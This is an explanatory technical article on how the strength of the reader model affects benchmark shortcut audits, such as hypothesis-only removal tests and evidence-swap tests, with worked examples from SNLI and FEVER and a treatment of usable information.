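# How the strength of the reader model changes the verdict of a benchmark shortcut audit

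## What a shortcut audit is and what the reader model does in it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each item pairs an input, such as a question with four answer options, with a label, the answer that the benchmark's builders count as correct. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of items on which its answer matches the label. Accuracy means little unless we compare it with the chance level, the accuracy a guesser would reach. The chance level is 25% on four-option questions, or higher if one label is more common than the others and the guesser always picks it.

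The builders of a benchmark claim that it tests some ability, such as reading a passage or recognising abuse. The claim fails if the items contain a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model reach the right answer without the ability. Suppose the task is to label comments as toxic or not, and nearly all the toxic ones contain a swear word. A program that only checks for swear words would score well but miss every insult in clean language. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) use the same case in *Data Checklist* to argue that builders should test their datasets the way programmers test software.

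A shortcut audit is a search for such patterns. Reading the items by hand rarely reveals them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that people look at examples one at a time, while these patterns are visible only across the whole dataset. So the auditor runs a model on the items, often after altering them, and infers from its score what the items require. This model is called the reader model, or the reader. It need not be one of the models later tested on the benchmark, and it can be much smaller and cheaper to run than they are.

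If the reader model scores at chance, either the pattern is absent or the reader failed to detect it, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. An auditor can check by repeating the audit with stronger readers, which is called a calibration rerun (unrelated to the calibration of probabilities). Sometimes the verdict reverses. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) reports an audit of SNLI, a well-known set of sentence pairs, in which the verdict with a weak reader was the opposite of the verdict with four stronger readers.

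### What makes a reader strong

Strength covers at least four properties, and a reader can have some without the others.

The most basic aspect of a reader's strength is the range of patterns it can represent. A linear reader gives every feature of the input a weight and adds up the results. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, write the equivalent for an item with a text t and an image v as f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v). The text contributes a fixed amount whatever the image shows, and the image contributes a fixed amount whatever the text says. Such a model cannot represent a caption that is friendly beside one picture and sarcastic beside another. Neural networks can, and to test whether trained networks gain accuracy from this ability, Hessel and Lee replaced their predictions with the best-fitting sum of a text part and an image part. On VQA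 2.0, a set of questions about pictures that its builders had balanced to make the picture necessary, this cut one network's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On seven tasks without such balancing, accuracy often fell little or not at all, so the ability mostly did not make the networks more accurate there.

A reader may also bring knowledge from pretraining, the stage in which a developer trains a model on a large body of general text. An SNLI item consists of a premise, a hypothesis, and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Feng and colleagues trained a reader based on BERT, a pretrained language model, on the hypothesis alone. It reached 70.1%, against 67.0% for a simpler model in earlier work. The three-point gain is modest, but it shows that the simpler model had missed part of the shortcut. Pretraining text can also contain the facts that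 a benchmark asks about, or the benchmark's own items with their answers, which causes a different kind of problem.

Training the reader on the benchmark also matters. A reader trained on thousands of labelled items can learn patterns specific to that dataset, such as the words its annotators tend to use when writing contradictions. A prompted reader sees at most a handful of labelled items, so a small trained model can expose a shortcut that a much larger prompted model misses.

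The prompt also affects the score of a reader without such training. If the prompt permits refusals, a chat model may decline every question whose image is missing, and the auditor then learns nothing about the items from its score of zero. Telling the same model to give its best guess, or including a few solved items in the prompt, can raise its score on the same benchmark.

### Removal tests and swap tests

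A removal test, also called a partial-input or blind test, hides the part of the input that should be needed to answer an item and checks whether the reader still scores above chance. The hidden part may be the premise in SNLI, the picture in a visual benchmark, or the question in a multiple-choice exam, leaving only the answer options (a choices-only test). Feng and colleagues describe four steps: choose the part to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training items, and score it on the cut-down test items. Auditors who use large language models may skip the training and prompt the model instead.

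The audit tries to reject the null hypothesis that the visible part gives the reader model no help, in which case the model's accuracy would equal chance. If the model scores well above chance, the auditor rejects the hypothesis and reports a shortcut. If it scores near chance, the auditor cannot reject the hypothesis, but Feng and colleagues warn against the natural conclusion that the dataset is clean. They argue that a low score only means that this model did not confirm some particular pattern in the part it had.

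A swap test keeps every item at full length and replaces its evidence with the evidence of another item. The question and the label stay as they were. Shao writes the null hypothesis as Acc_full = Acc_shuf, where Acc_full is the reader's accuracy with the right evidence and Acc_shuf its accuracy with shuffled evidence, and measures the departure from it as

ΔEvi = Acc_full − Acc_shuf

A reader that gets 90% of the items right with the proper evidence and 60% with shuffled evidence has a ΔEvi of 0.30. Because the result of a single shuffle may be due to chance, Shao averages over eight shuffles and recommends at least twenty. The auditor reports that the evidence matters if ΔEvi is clearly above zero and that it goes unused if ΔEvi is near zero.

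If the reader is too weak to find anything, a dataset with a shortcut will therefore pass a removal test, and a sound dataset will fail a swap test.

### How weak and strong readers go wrong

| Situation | Removal test | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is too weak for the pattern | Score at chance, report of "clean": false clean verdict | ΔEvi near 0, report of unused evidence: false alarm |
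| The reader already knows the answer from pretraining | Score above chance with no giveaway in the visible part: false alarm | Score stays high with the wrong evidence, ΔEvi near 0: false alarm |
| A trivial pattern links the evidence to the rest of the item, and the reader can exploit it | Score at chance, because half the pattern is out of sight: false clean verdict | ΔEvi large, report that the evidence matters: false clean verdict |

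Shao calls the weak reader's mistake in a swap test a false negative, because the statistic does not detect a dependence that exists. For anyone deciding about the dataset, the mistake is a false alarm, because the audit reports a fault in items that are fine.

Prior knowledge affects the audit differently. Suppose a reading test gives a passage about Paris and asks which river runs through the city. A large language model can answer correctly with the passage hidden, and may well still do so when the passage is replaced with one about Cairo. Both tests then indicate a fault, although the wording doesn't give the answer away and a reader who didn't know the geography would have to read the passage. This is a false alarm about the item's wording, but a correct warning that the item cannot measure reading in any model that knows as much geography, as many of the models a benchmark will score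 do. Either way, a bigger reader makes the problem worse, so an auditor cannot avoid error just by choosing the strongest model available.

Some shortcuts depend on both the evidence and the rest of the item, and neither test detects them. Feng and colleagues deliberately built one by putting a code word in each SNLI premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the pair determined the label but neither word alone carried any information about it. A reader given only one of the sentences gains nothing from the code, while a reader given both can label every item correctly without understanding either sentence. In a swap test, shuffling the premises would break up the pairs and lower accuracy from 100% to about a third. ΔEvi would then be about 0.67, which would look like healthy use of evidence. Shao acknowledges that the test measures sensitivity to which evidence an item carries, not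 the quality of the reasoning.

Real data contain milder versions. When Feng and colleagues gave their BERT reader the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the items it had got wrong with the hypothesis alone. The noun looks useless to a human, so they attribute the gain to a shortcut.

A removal test that finds a shortcut shows only that models could use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether they do. They picked 600 examples, from SNLI and a related dataset, that a model had got right either from part of the input or from little more than the words used. They then rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed while the target sentence stayed the same. A model that relied on the shortcut would keep giving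 the old label. Their full-input model gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. So a model trained on a dataset with a strong shortcut can still, for the most part, use the context.

### A toy example: exclusive-or

A toy case makes the arithmetic of a weak reader's two errors easier to follow. Each item contains two cues, each of them 0 or 1, with the four combinations equally common. The label is the exclusive-or of the cues, which is 1 if exactly one cue is 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither cue alone helps predict the label, which is 1 half the time whatever that cue's value, but the two together determine it. The textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* gives the function as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A linear reader cannot represent the last term, because it has a weight for x₁ and a weight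 for x₂ but none for their product. The course exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* fits a linear model to the four combinations by least squares and gets zero for both weights and an output of 0.5 for every input. Such a reader can only guess, so it scores 50%.

Both cues can be in the visible part of a removal test. In a choices-only test, for example, x₁ might record whether the first option is the longest and x₂ whether it contains a number. Anyone who knows the rule can then answer every item without seeing the question. The linear reader scores 50%, so the auditor reaches a false clean verdict. A nonlinear reader, such as a small neural network, scores 100%.

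If one cue is in the question and the other is in the evidence, the item is sound, at least in the sense that nobody can answer it without the evidence. The linear reader scores 50% with either the right or shuffled evidence, so its ΔEvi is 0 and the auditor raises a false alarm. The nonlinear reader scores 100% with the right evidence. Shuffling turns its second cue into a random bit, so its accuracy drops to 50% and its ΔEvi is 0.5.

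Hessel and Lee ran a larger experiment of this type, with half the information in each input. They drew pairs of random vectors, turned one vector into the "text" and the other into the "image", and made the label depend on whether the two vectors pointed in broadly the same direction. Their linear model reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 99.0% and a polynomial classifier 99.6%.

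The linear reader could score above 50%. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (Seilkhan and Taizhanov, 2026) gives the standard proof that no straight line puts all four combinations on the right side, but a line can get three of them right. A reader that landed on such a line would score 75% in the removal test and show a ΔEvi of 0.25 in the swap test. Something similar happened in the paper's own experiment, which used four noisy clusters of points instead of the four exact combinations. Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, got 71% of the test points right. Its log loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability, was 0.696, slightly worse than the 0.693 a model would get by outputting 0.5 every time. Most likely its outputs were just above or just below 0.5. Its accuracy made it look fairly competent even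 though it had extracted almost nothing.

### Usable information

A finer measure has to take the reader into account, and Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical treatment of information, does not. In the toy example, the two cues carry one full bit about the label, whoever reads them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would recover them, but an observer with ordinary computing power cannot use that information.

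Their remedy is to define information relative to a family V, the set of models that the observer is able to use. The conditional entropy of the label Y given the input X is the lowest average loss that any model in the family achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the model f, given the input X, assigns to the correct label. A model that is certain and right pays nothing, and one that outputs 0.5 pays one bit. (Strictly the minimum is an infimum, a bound that models may only approach.) H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity with an empty input, when a model can do no more than match how common each label is. Usable information is the difference between them:

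I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues also require that the models in the family be free to ignore the input, which keeps the quantity from falling below zero. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the quantity as an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of total information but little usable information.

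Exclusive-or is about the smallest case of that. Without input, the label's entropy is 1 bit for both readers. The nonlinear reader reaches a loss of 0, so its usable information is 1 bit. The linear reader's loss cannot go below 1 bit. This reader computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns it into a probability. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^−z) where the label is 1 and log₂(1 + e^z) where the label is 0. The values of z add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b over the two input combinations with label 1, and to the same total over the two with label 0, so the four exponents average to zero. Because log₂(1 + e^u) is a convex function of u, the average loss is at least its value at u = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A constant output of 0.5 attains that bound, so the linear reader's usable information is I_V = 1 − 1 = 0.

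For the version with one cue in the question Q and one in the evidence E, the matching quantity is H_V(Y|Q) − H_V(Y|Q, E), which measures what the evidence adds to the question. It is again 0 for the linear reader and 1 bit for the nonlinear one. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use this conditional form to measure how much one part of an input adds to another. ΔEvi is related to this quantity but can differ from it, because a swap test feeds mismatched items to one trained reader, and that reader may rely on evidence it could have done without. In simulated data from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), classifiers with similarly low error depend on the same variable to different degrees. A positive ΔEvi therefore shows only that this reader uses the evidence, not that the items require it.

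In one dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the swear-word shortcut looks considerably more dominant when the reader is DistilGPT2 than when it is BERT. With BERT, Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits of usable information in the tweets and 0.490 bits in a list of 50 potentially offensive words alone, or about two thirds as much. With the language model DistilGPT2, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits in the tweets and 0.563 bits in offensive words, or nearly nine tenths as much. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues had their model generate the label as text and may have used a different word list.

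A larger model family can extract less usable information than a smaller one it contains. Usable information is the entropy of the labels without the input minus their entropy with it. Xu and colleagues prove that if one family contains another, neither entropy is higher for the larger family. The difference between the two entropies can still be smaller. Suppose 90% of the labels are 1, and a small family can output only a probability of 0.5 or complete certainty. Without the input, its best option is 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If one of its models gets every item right from the input, its usable information is 1 bit. The family of all functions can predict the 90% rate without the input, so it starts from an entropy of only 0.47 bits and can gain no more than that. Ethayarajh and colleagues add the condition that both families can model the label distribution. The starting entropies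 are then equal, and the larger family cannot extract less. Calibration reruns meet the containment condition only loosely, since a transformer and a word-count model are seldom strictly nested.

All this applies to the best model in each family, with unlimited data. An auditor has a finite training set and uses whatever model the training produces. Xu and colleagues bound the error of the estimate by a sum of two terms. Both typically shrink as the data grow, and one is larger for more complex families. A powerful reader with too few items can overfit, fitting the quirks of its training items and doing worse on new ones. In the exclusive-or example, suppose a network was trained on only three of the four combinations and gives the correct label of the fourth a probability of 1%. Its average loss is then about 1.7 bits, and its estimated usable information is about −0.7 bits, well below the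 linear reader's zero.

Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a milder form of this on SNLI. The estimates for four pretrained models were close together for the first three passes through the training data, then fell. They were lowest by the tenth pass, although test accuracy was only slightly below its peak. An auditor can at least check whether the amount of data is limiting the estimate by retraining on smaller portions of it. For BERT on SNLI, training on 80% of the items gave, on average, the same estimate as training on all of them.

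## SNLI: a weak reader finds the premise unused, stronger readers find it used

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, is a set of about 570,000 pairs of English sentences, each consisting of a premise and a hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took the premises from a collection of photo captions. Paid online workers saw each caption without its photo and wrote three new captions as hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). For a tenth of the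 pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing the intended one. The majority label matched the intended label 91% of the time.

Workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, so each premise appears with all three labels and does not help predict the label on its own. The hypothesis alone can hint at the label, because workers who have to invent many false captions fall into habits that differ from label to label.

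### What removal tests found

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured the effect of those habits by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, fastText, is a simple one that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since sleeping rules out almost anything a person in a photo might be doing. They also contained "cat", probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones added a purpose or an adjective that the caption did not support. This made them longer, and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words were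 neutral. The workers may have picked up some of these patterns from the example in their instructions, which has "animals" and "outdoors" in the true caption and a purpose ("to catch a stick") in the neutral one.

Stronger readers raised the figure only a little. Feng and colleagues' BERT reader, for example, reached 70.1%. On a filtered version of SNLI, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found 64% for Naive Bayes, a simple word-count classifier, and 72% for BERT. An auditor would report a shortcut with any of these readers. Each cue is a word in a single sentence or the sentence's length, so a reader that only adds up word weights can find it. Gururangan and colleagues also got similar results with logistic regression, the type of reader that goes wrong in the swap test below.

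One of Feng and colleagues' test items shows how the last noun of the premise helped raise their reader's score to 74.6%. The premise describes a young boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis has him crying. The reader predicted "entailment" from the hypothesis alone, but "contradiction" when the word "camera" was added. The training items with the most similar BERT representations included other children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying. People in captions tend to smile at cameras, so the word "camera" was indirect evidence of the smile, which was not in the reader's input.

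No removal test would find this pattern, because the noun alone appears about equally often with all three labels. Feng and colleagues treat the noun as a shortcut, which is convincing for "camera" but less so for "train", which comes from a caption about a boy with a toy train. The hypothesis there is that a boy is playing with toys, and a person who saw only the word "train" would also find entailment more likely. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore reflect legitimate use of evidence, and the experiment cannot separate this from use of a shortcut. It does show that some of the information about the label lies in how the premise and hypothesis fit together.

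### The swap test and its five readers

In May 2026, Shao ran the swap test on SNLI with K = 8 random permutations of the premises across the test set. After a permutation, the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" might follow a caption about a soccer match.

The weakest reader was logistic regression on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts in which rare words count for more. Logistic regression is a linear reader that picks the label whose word weights have the highest total. The four stronger readers were pretrained transformers: BERT; DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT; ELECTRA-small, a compact model with a different pretraining task; and SciBERT, which has BERT's design but was trained on scientific papers.

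| Reader | ΔEvi on SNLI | Standard deviation over 8 shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | −0.010 | 0.005 |
| BERT | 0.3671 | 0.0036 |
| DistilBERT | 0.2954 | 0.0051 |
| ELECTRA-small | 0.2558 | 0.0039 |
| SciBERT | 0.2639 | 0.0061 |

An auditor who saw only the first row would report that SNLI's labels do not depend on its premises. In the other four rows, accuracy falls by 26 to 37 percentage points when the premises are wrong.

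The last column is the population standard deviation of the eight results, which measures how much they vary from shuffle to shuffle. With eight shuffles, the uncertainty of the mean is about 2.6 times smaller. Shao repeated the BERT test with 50 shuffles and again found a standard deviation of about 0.004. All four transformer results are more than forty standard deviations above zero, so chance variation between shuffles cannot explain them.

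The column leaves out variation between training runs, though, which can be larger than the variation it includes. On another dataset, FEVER, a second training run of SciBERT changed ΔEvi by 0.024. The difference between ELECTRA-small and SciBERT in the table is a third of that, so it probably means nothing.

The slightly negative ΔEvi for logistic regression shows that the model gave some weight to the words of the premise, although the right premises helped it no more than random ones. If it had given them no weight, shuffling the premises could not have changed any of its answers, and both ΔEvi and the standard deviation would have been exactly zero.

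Shao's rule calls for calibration reruns only when the weak reader gives a ΔEvi near zero. The auditor then repeats the swap test with stronger readers and adds removal tests on each part of the input. If ΔEvi stays near zero, the auditor puts the dataset in a warning category. If it is consistently and clearly positive, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the evidence makes no difference, but only for the type of reader tested. The rule has no numerical threshold for "near zero", which hardly matters for a jump from −0.010 to 0.26 but would matter in a closer case. Skipping the rerun when the weak reader gives a clearly positive value makes sense if the auditor is worried about missing a dependence on the evidence. However, the rule includes no check for positive values that come from a trivial pattern, like the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in both sentences.

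### Why a sum of word weights cannot use the premise

The result for logistic regression follows from its form and from the way Bowman and colleagues built SNLI. The reader's score is a sum of the kind that Hessel and Lee wrote for a text and an image. For a premise P, a hypothesis H and a label c, the score is

s_c(P, H) = a_c(P) + b_c(H) + k_c

where a_c(P) is the total weight of the premise's words for that label, b_c(H) the total weight of the hypothesis's words, and k_c a constant. (Common TF-IDF software also rescales each text to a standard length, which disturbs the sum slightly.)

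Now take two of the three hypotheses that a worker wrote for the same premise, H₁ and H₂, and ask how much more the reader favours a label for one than for the other:

s_c(P, H₁) − s_c(P, H₂) = b_c(H₁) − b_c(H₂)

The premise has cancelled out, so for each label the reader ranks the three hypotheses in the same order whatever the caption. If its task were to pick the entailed hypothesis by score, swapping the caption could never change its answer, and ΔEvi would be exactly zero.

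The reader labels each SNLI hypothesis separately, so the premise can still have one effect, which is to push all three of its hypotheses towards the same label. This seldom helps, because each premise comes with one hypothesis of each kind. If the words of a premise favoured entailment strongly enough to decide all three answers, the reader would get one right and two wrong.

Logistic regression fits best when, over all training items whose premise contains a given word, the average probability it assigns to each label matches the share of those items with that label. (With TF-IDF features the average is weighted, and a penalty on large weights makes the match approximate.) In SNLI that share is close to a third for every label, whatever the word. If the hypothesis terms alone already give an average of a third, the best weight for the premise word is zero.

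A reader that treats the premise and hypothesis as separate bags of words can gain only a little from the premise. "Sleeping" in a hypothesis usually signals a contradiction, but less so when the premise also shows someone asleep. The reader can allow for this by lowering its score for contradiction whenever "sleeping" occurs in the premise. That also lowers the score for the premise's other hypotheses, including the one that really is a contradiction, so much of the gain is lost. *Reading Why* (2026) reports that on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with added explanations, such a model reached at most 65.7%, against 64.8% for the hypothesis alone.

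In Shao's removal tests, SciBERT scored 0.3365 when given only the premise, which is chance accuracy. Since even a strong reader can't predict the label from the premise alone, the weak reader's failure to do so is due to the dataset's design rather than the reader's weakness.

The premise helps only in combination with the hypothesis. For example, the premise might describe someone asleep or someone running, and the hypothesis might say that the person is asleep or that the person is running. The two matching pairs are entailments, and the other two are contradictions. This is exclusive-or again, with sentences in place of the two cues, so no model that only adds up word weights can classify all four pairs correctly.

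A linear classifier can avoid this problem if it has features that combine words from both sentences. Bowman and colleagues built one in 2015. Besides the words of the hypothesis, its features included every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech, and similar pairings of two-word phrases. It could therefore give "running" paired with "running" a different weight from "running" paired with "sitting". Its accuracy was 78.2%, well above anything a hypothesis-only reader has achieved. The model in *Reading Why* that represents each word by a learned vector reached 77.79% without using word order. Either would probably have made a better first reader than plain TF-IDF with little extra computation, although nobody seems to have measured ΔEvi for either.

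### Why the premise can matter when the hypothesis gives so much away

Besides running the premise-only test, Shao trained SciBERT on the hypotheses alone. It got 59.75% of the items right, so SNLI fails the removal test but passes the swap test with the same reader.

Both results can be true because they concern different items. Suppose, for simplicity, that a share g of the hypotheses reveal their label and that the reader guesses at random among the three labels on the rest. Its accuracy is then g + (1 − g)/3 = 0.5975, so g is about 0.40, and the other 60% of the items would still need the premise. In reality, many hypotheses make one label more likely without settling it, but the arithmetic shows that a benchmark can have a strong shortcut and still contain many items that need the premise.

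The figure of 0.5975 also depends on the reader. It is lower than the 67% to 72% reported in other studies, and lower than the word-count result in *Reading Why*. One possible reason is the amount of training data, which Shao does not state for SNLI. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), the same hypothesis-only network reached 60.2% when trained on 8,300 pairs and 69.0% when trained on 500,000. SciBERT's training on scientific prose may also have prepared it poorly for image captions. For either reason, an auditor who took 0.5975 as the size of the shortcut would underestimate it.

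BERT seems to be less accurate with swapped premises than with the hypothesis alone, which suggests that a reader given a useless premise does not simply fall back on the hypothesis. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a ΔEvi of 0.3671 means that BERT got at most 63.3% right with swapped premises. Shao does not report full-input accuracy, but if it was close to the 88.28% that Feng and colleagues obtained with BERT, accuracy with swapped premises was about 52%. Their hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.10%. SciBERT's accuracy with swapped premises was below 59.75% unless its full-input accuracy was above 86.1%.

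A wrong premise can lower accuracy more than a missing one because the reader still uses it. The reader was trained on pairs in which both sentences describe the same photo, so it treats a hypothesis about a different scene as false. When a hypothesis about dogs follows a caption about soccer, "contradiction" is a sensible answer, even if the original label was "entailment". Bowman and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested an SNLI-trained network on SICK, another dataset of sentence pairs, where it labelled more of the neutral pairs "contradiction" than "neutral". A reader that answered "contradiction" to every mismatched pair would score about a third, however many cues the hypotheses contained.

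ΔEvi is therefore the sum of two effects:

ΔEvi = (Acc_full − Acc_hyp) + (Acc_hyp − Acc_shuf)

where Acc_hyp is hypothesis-only accuracy. The first bracket is what the right premise adds, and the second is the damage that a wrong one does. With Feng and colleagues' accuracies for BERT, each comes to about 18 points. For ELECTRA-small, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The right premise adds 28 points, slightly more than the whole of Shao's ΔEvi for that model, which leaves no room for damage. These sums mix separate training runs and are rough. They are still a warning against ranking readers by ΔEvi: BERT has the largest value in Shao's table, and it may well gain less from the premise than ELECTRA-small does.

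### Whether trained models ignore the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger edited the context of 600 examples to change the label. Half of these come from SNLI, with 50 for each of the six possible label changes. In one example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, a caption about her walking an ox through a green field, contradicts this. In the edited premise she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

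RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with longer pretraining, gave the new label for 73% of the SNLI examples on average. The 42% for changes from neutral to entailment comes from only 50 examples and could be off by 14 points in either direction. Srikanth and Rudinger also ran a bag-of-words reader on both sentences, and it gave the new label only 16% of the time. The additive formula predicts this low score because a new premise barely changes the sum, so the reader repeats its old answer, which is now wrong.

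Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less favorable results. They paid crowd workers to revise SNLI premises so that a different label applied, changing no more than necessary. BERT, trained on the full dataset, scored 90.4% on the original pairs and 54.3% on those with revised premises. The accuracy of their hypothesis-only network fell from 69.0% to 15.4%. BERT was clearly using the premise, since it did much better than the hypothesis-only network on the revised pairs, but it still got nearly half of them wrong.

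The two experiments used different models, and the edits were probably not equally difficult. Moving a girl from a green field to the Sahara changes the whole scene. One of the crowd workers' edits only replaced "grill" with "chair" in a caption about a laughing young man, which changed the label of "A man is outside" from entailment to neutral. To catch that change, a reader has to notice one word and know that grills are usually outdoors. Both results most plausibly mean that trained models use the premise when it clearly indicates the label, and rely more on patterns in how the hypotheses were written when the premise is subtle.

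Gururangan and colleagues had earlier reached the harsher conclusion that models of the time relied heavily on artifacts. They split the test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap supports their conclusion, but a model that relied only on the classifier's cues would score close to zero on the second group, so 72.7% is also good evidence that the model used the premise.

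A reader can use the premise without reasoning from it. Some workers wrote a true caption by deleting words from the original, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A reader can exploit this by counting shared words. When Bowman and colleagues limited their classifier to word overlap, a similar measure for phrases, and the difference in length, it got 50.4% of the items right without any information about what the words meant. Swapping the premises destroys the overlap, so a reader that only counted shared words would have a positive ΔEvi. Some part of the transformers' values may come from such counting.

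### Larger readers

The four transformers are small by the standards of 2026, and all are encoders, which turn a text into a representation for a classifier and do not generate answers. Shao calls the selection budget-limited. These models are still enough to overturn the first verdict, because a single reader that gains accuracy from the premise proves that the premise contains useful information. They leave open what a swap test with a large language model would show, and no published swap test on SNLI appears to have used one.

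Such a model would almost certainly have a positive ΔEvi. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) gave six large language models twelve solved examples each and tested them on 1,000 SNLI items. The models scored between 82.1% and 89.8%, at least ten points above the best hypothesis-only results. They may have used the premise, or they may have remembered the answers, since SNLI has been public since 2015. If they remembered the answers, ΔEvi would understate how much the items depend on their premises.

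Results on MNLI, a sister dataset, make memorisation the less likely explanation. MNLI has the same three labels as SNLI but takes its premises from a wider range of texts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested several large language models on MNLI hypotheses without their premises. The six models with comparable scores kept between 17% and 39% of their advantage over chance. The best of them, OLMo 3 32B, was right about 55% of the time, no better than the 54.3% of a logistic regression trained on MNLI hypotheses. For the open models, the paper also checked whether an item's text appeared in public pretraining data, and found that this made no difference to how well the models coped with damaged input. The check covered only exact matches in a predecessor of OLMo 3's training data, so it cannot rule out memorisation.

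General knowledge could also distort the test. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that three older model families, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" for a random premise if they had labeled the hypothesis true on its own. SNLI leaves little room for this, because general knowledge can't settle whether an unnamed woman in a photo is selling bamboo sticks. The risk is greater for benchmarks with claims about real people and places.

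## FEVER and HotpotQA: a verdict that held and a test that could not decide

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 185,445 short factual claims for models to check against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating a claim or replacing one name with another. Separately, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified the label. For instance, a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island.

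Claims labeled NotEnoughInfo have no marked evidence sentences because the annotators found none that supported or refuted them. Anyone who trains a reader on FEVER therefore has to choose substitute text as evidence for these claims, and how to interpret a swap test depends heavily on that choice.

### Weak and strong readers agree

Shao ran the swap test on FEVER with the same five readers as on SNLI. ΔEvi was 0.13 for logistic regression, 0.681 for BERT, 0.658 for SciBERT, 0.643 for ELECTRA-small and 0.642 for DistilBERT. A second training run of SciBERT gave 0.634. The effect was about five times as large with the stronger transformer readers, but the verdict was still that the evidence matters.

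The weak reader probably reached that verdict for a different reason. In SNLI, logistic regression could not predict the label from the premise alone, because each premise came with all three labels. FEVER is not balanced this way, so the words of the evidence alone can favour a label. For example, if the stand-in text differs in vocabulary from the marked sentences, the reader can recognise "not enough information" without looking at the claim. Shuffling removes that advantage and so produces a positive ΔEvi, even though the reader relied on a shortcut. Shao does not report evidence-only accuracy for FEVER, which would show how much of the 0.13 arises this way.

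Transformers can also use the word overlap between a claim and its evidence. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports an overlap of 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for the rest, so it warns that models may learn to count shared words.

### What abstention does to ΔEvi

In every shuffle of the evidence, Shao's reader answered "not enough information" for 1,980 to 1,994 of the 2,000 test items. That answer is sensible when the evidence doesn't match the claim, but the audit counts it as wrong for every claim labeled supported or refuted.

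Let n be the share of test items with the label "not enough information". A reader that always abstains on shuffled evidence scores n, so

ΔEvi ≈ Acc_full − n

For such a reader, the swap test adds nothing to what its ordinary accuracy already shows.

Shao does not give the label mix of the 2,000 items. FEVER's development set has equal numbers of each label, but n cannot have been a third here if BERT abstained this often, because BERT's accuracy with the right evidence would then exceed 100%. In FEVER's training set n is 24.5%, which would put the transformers' full accuracy at a believable 88% to 93%.

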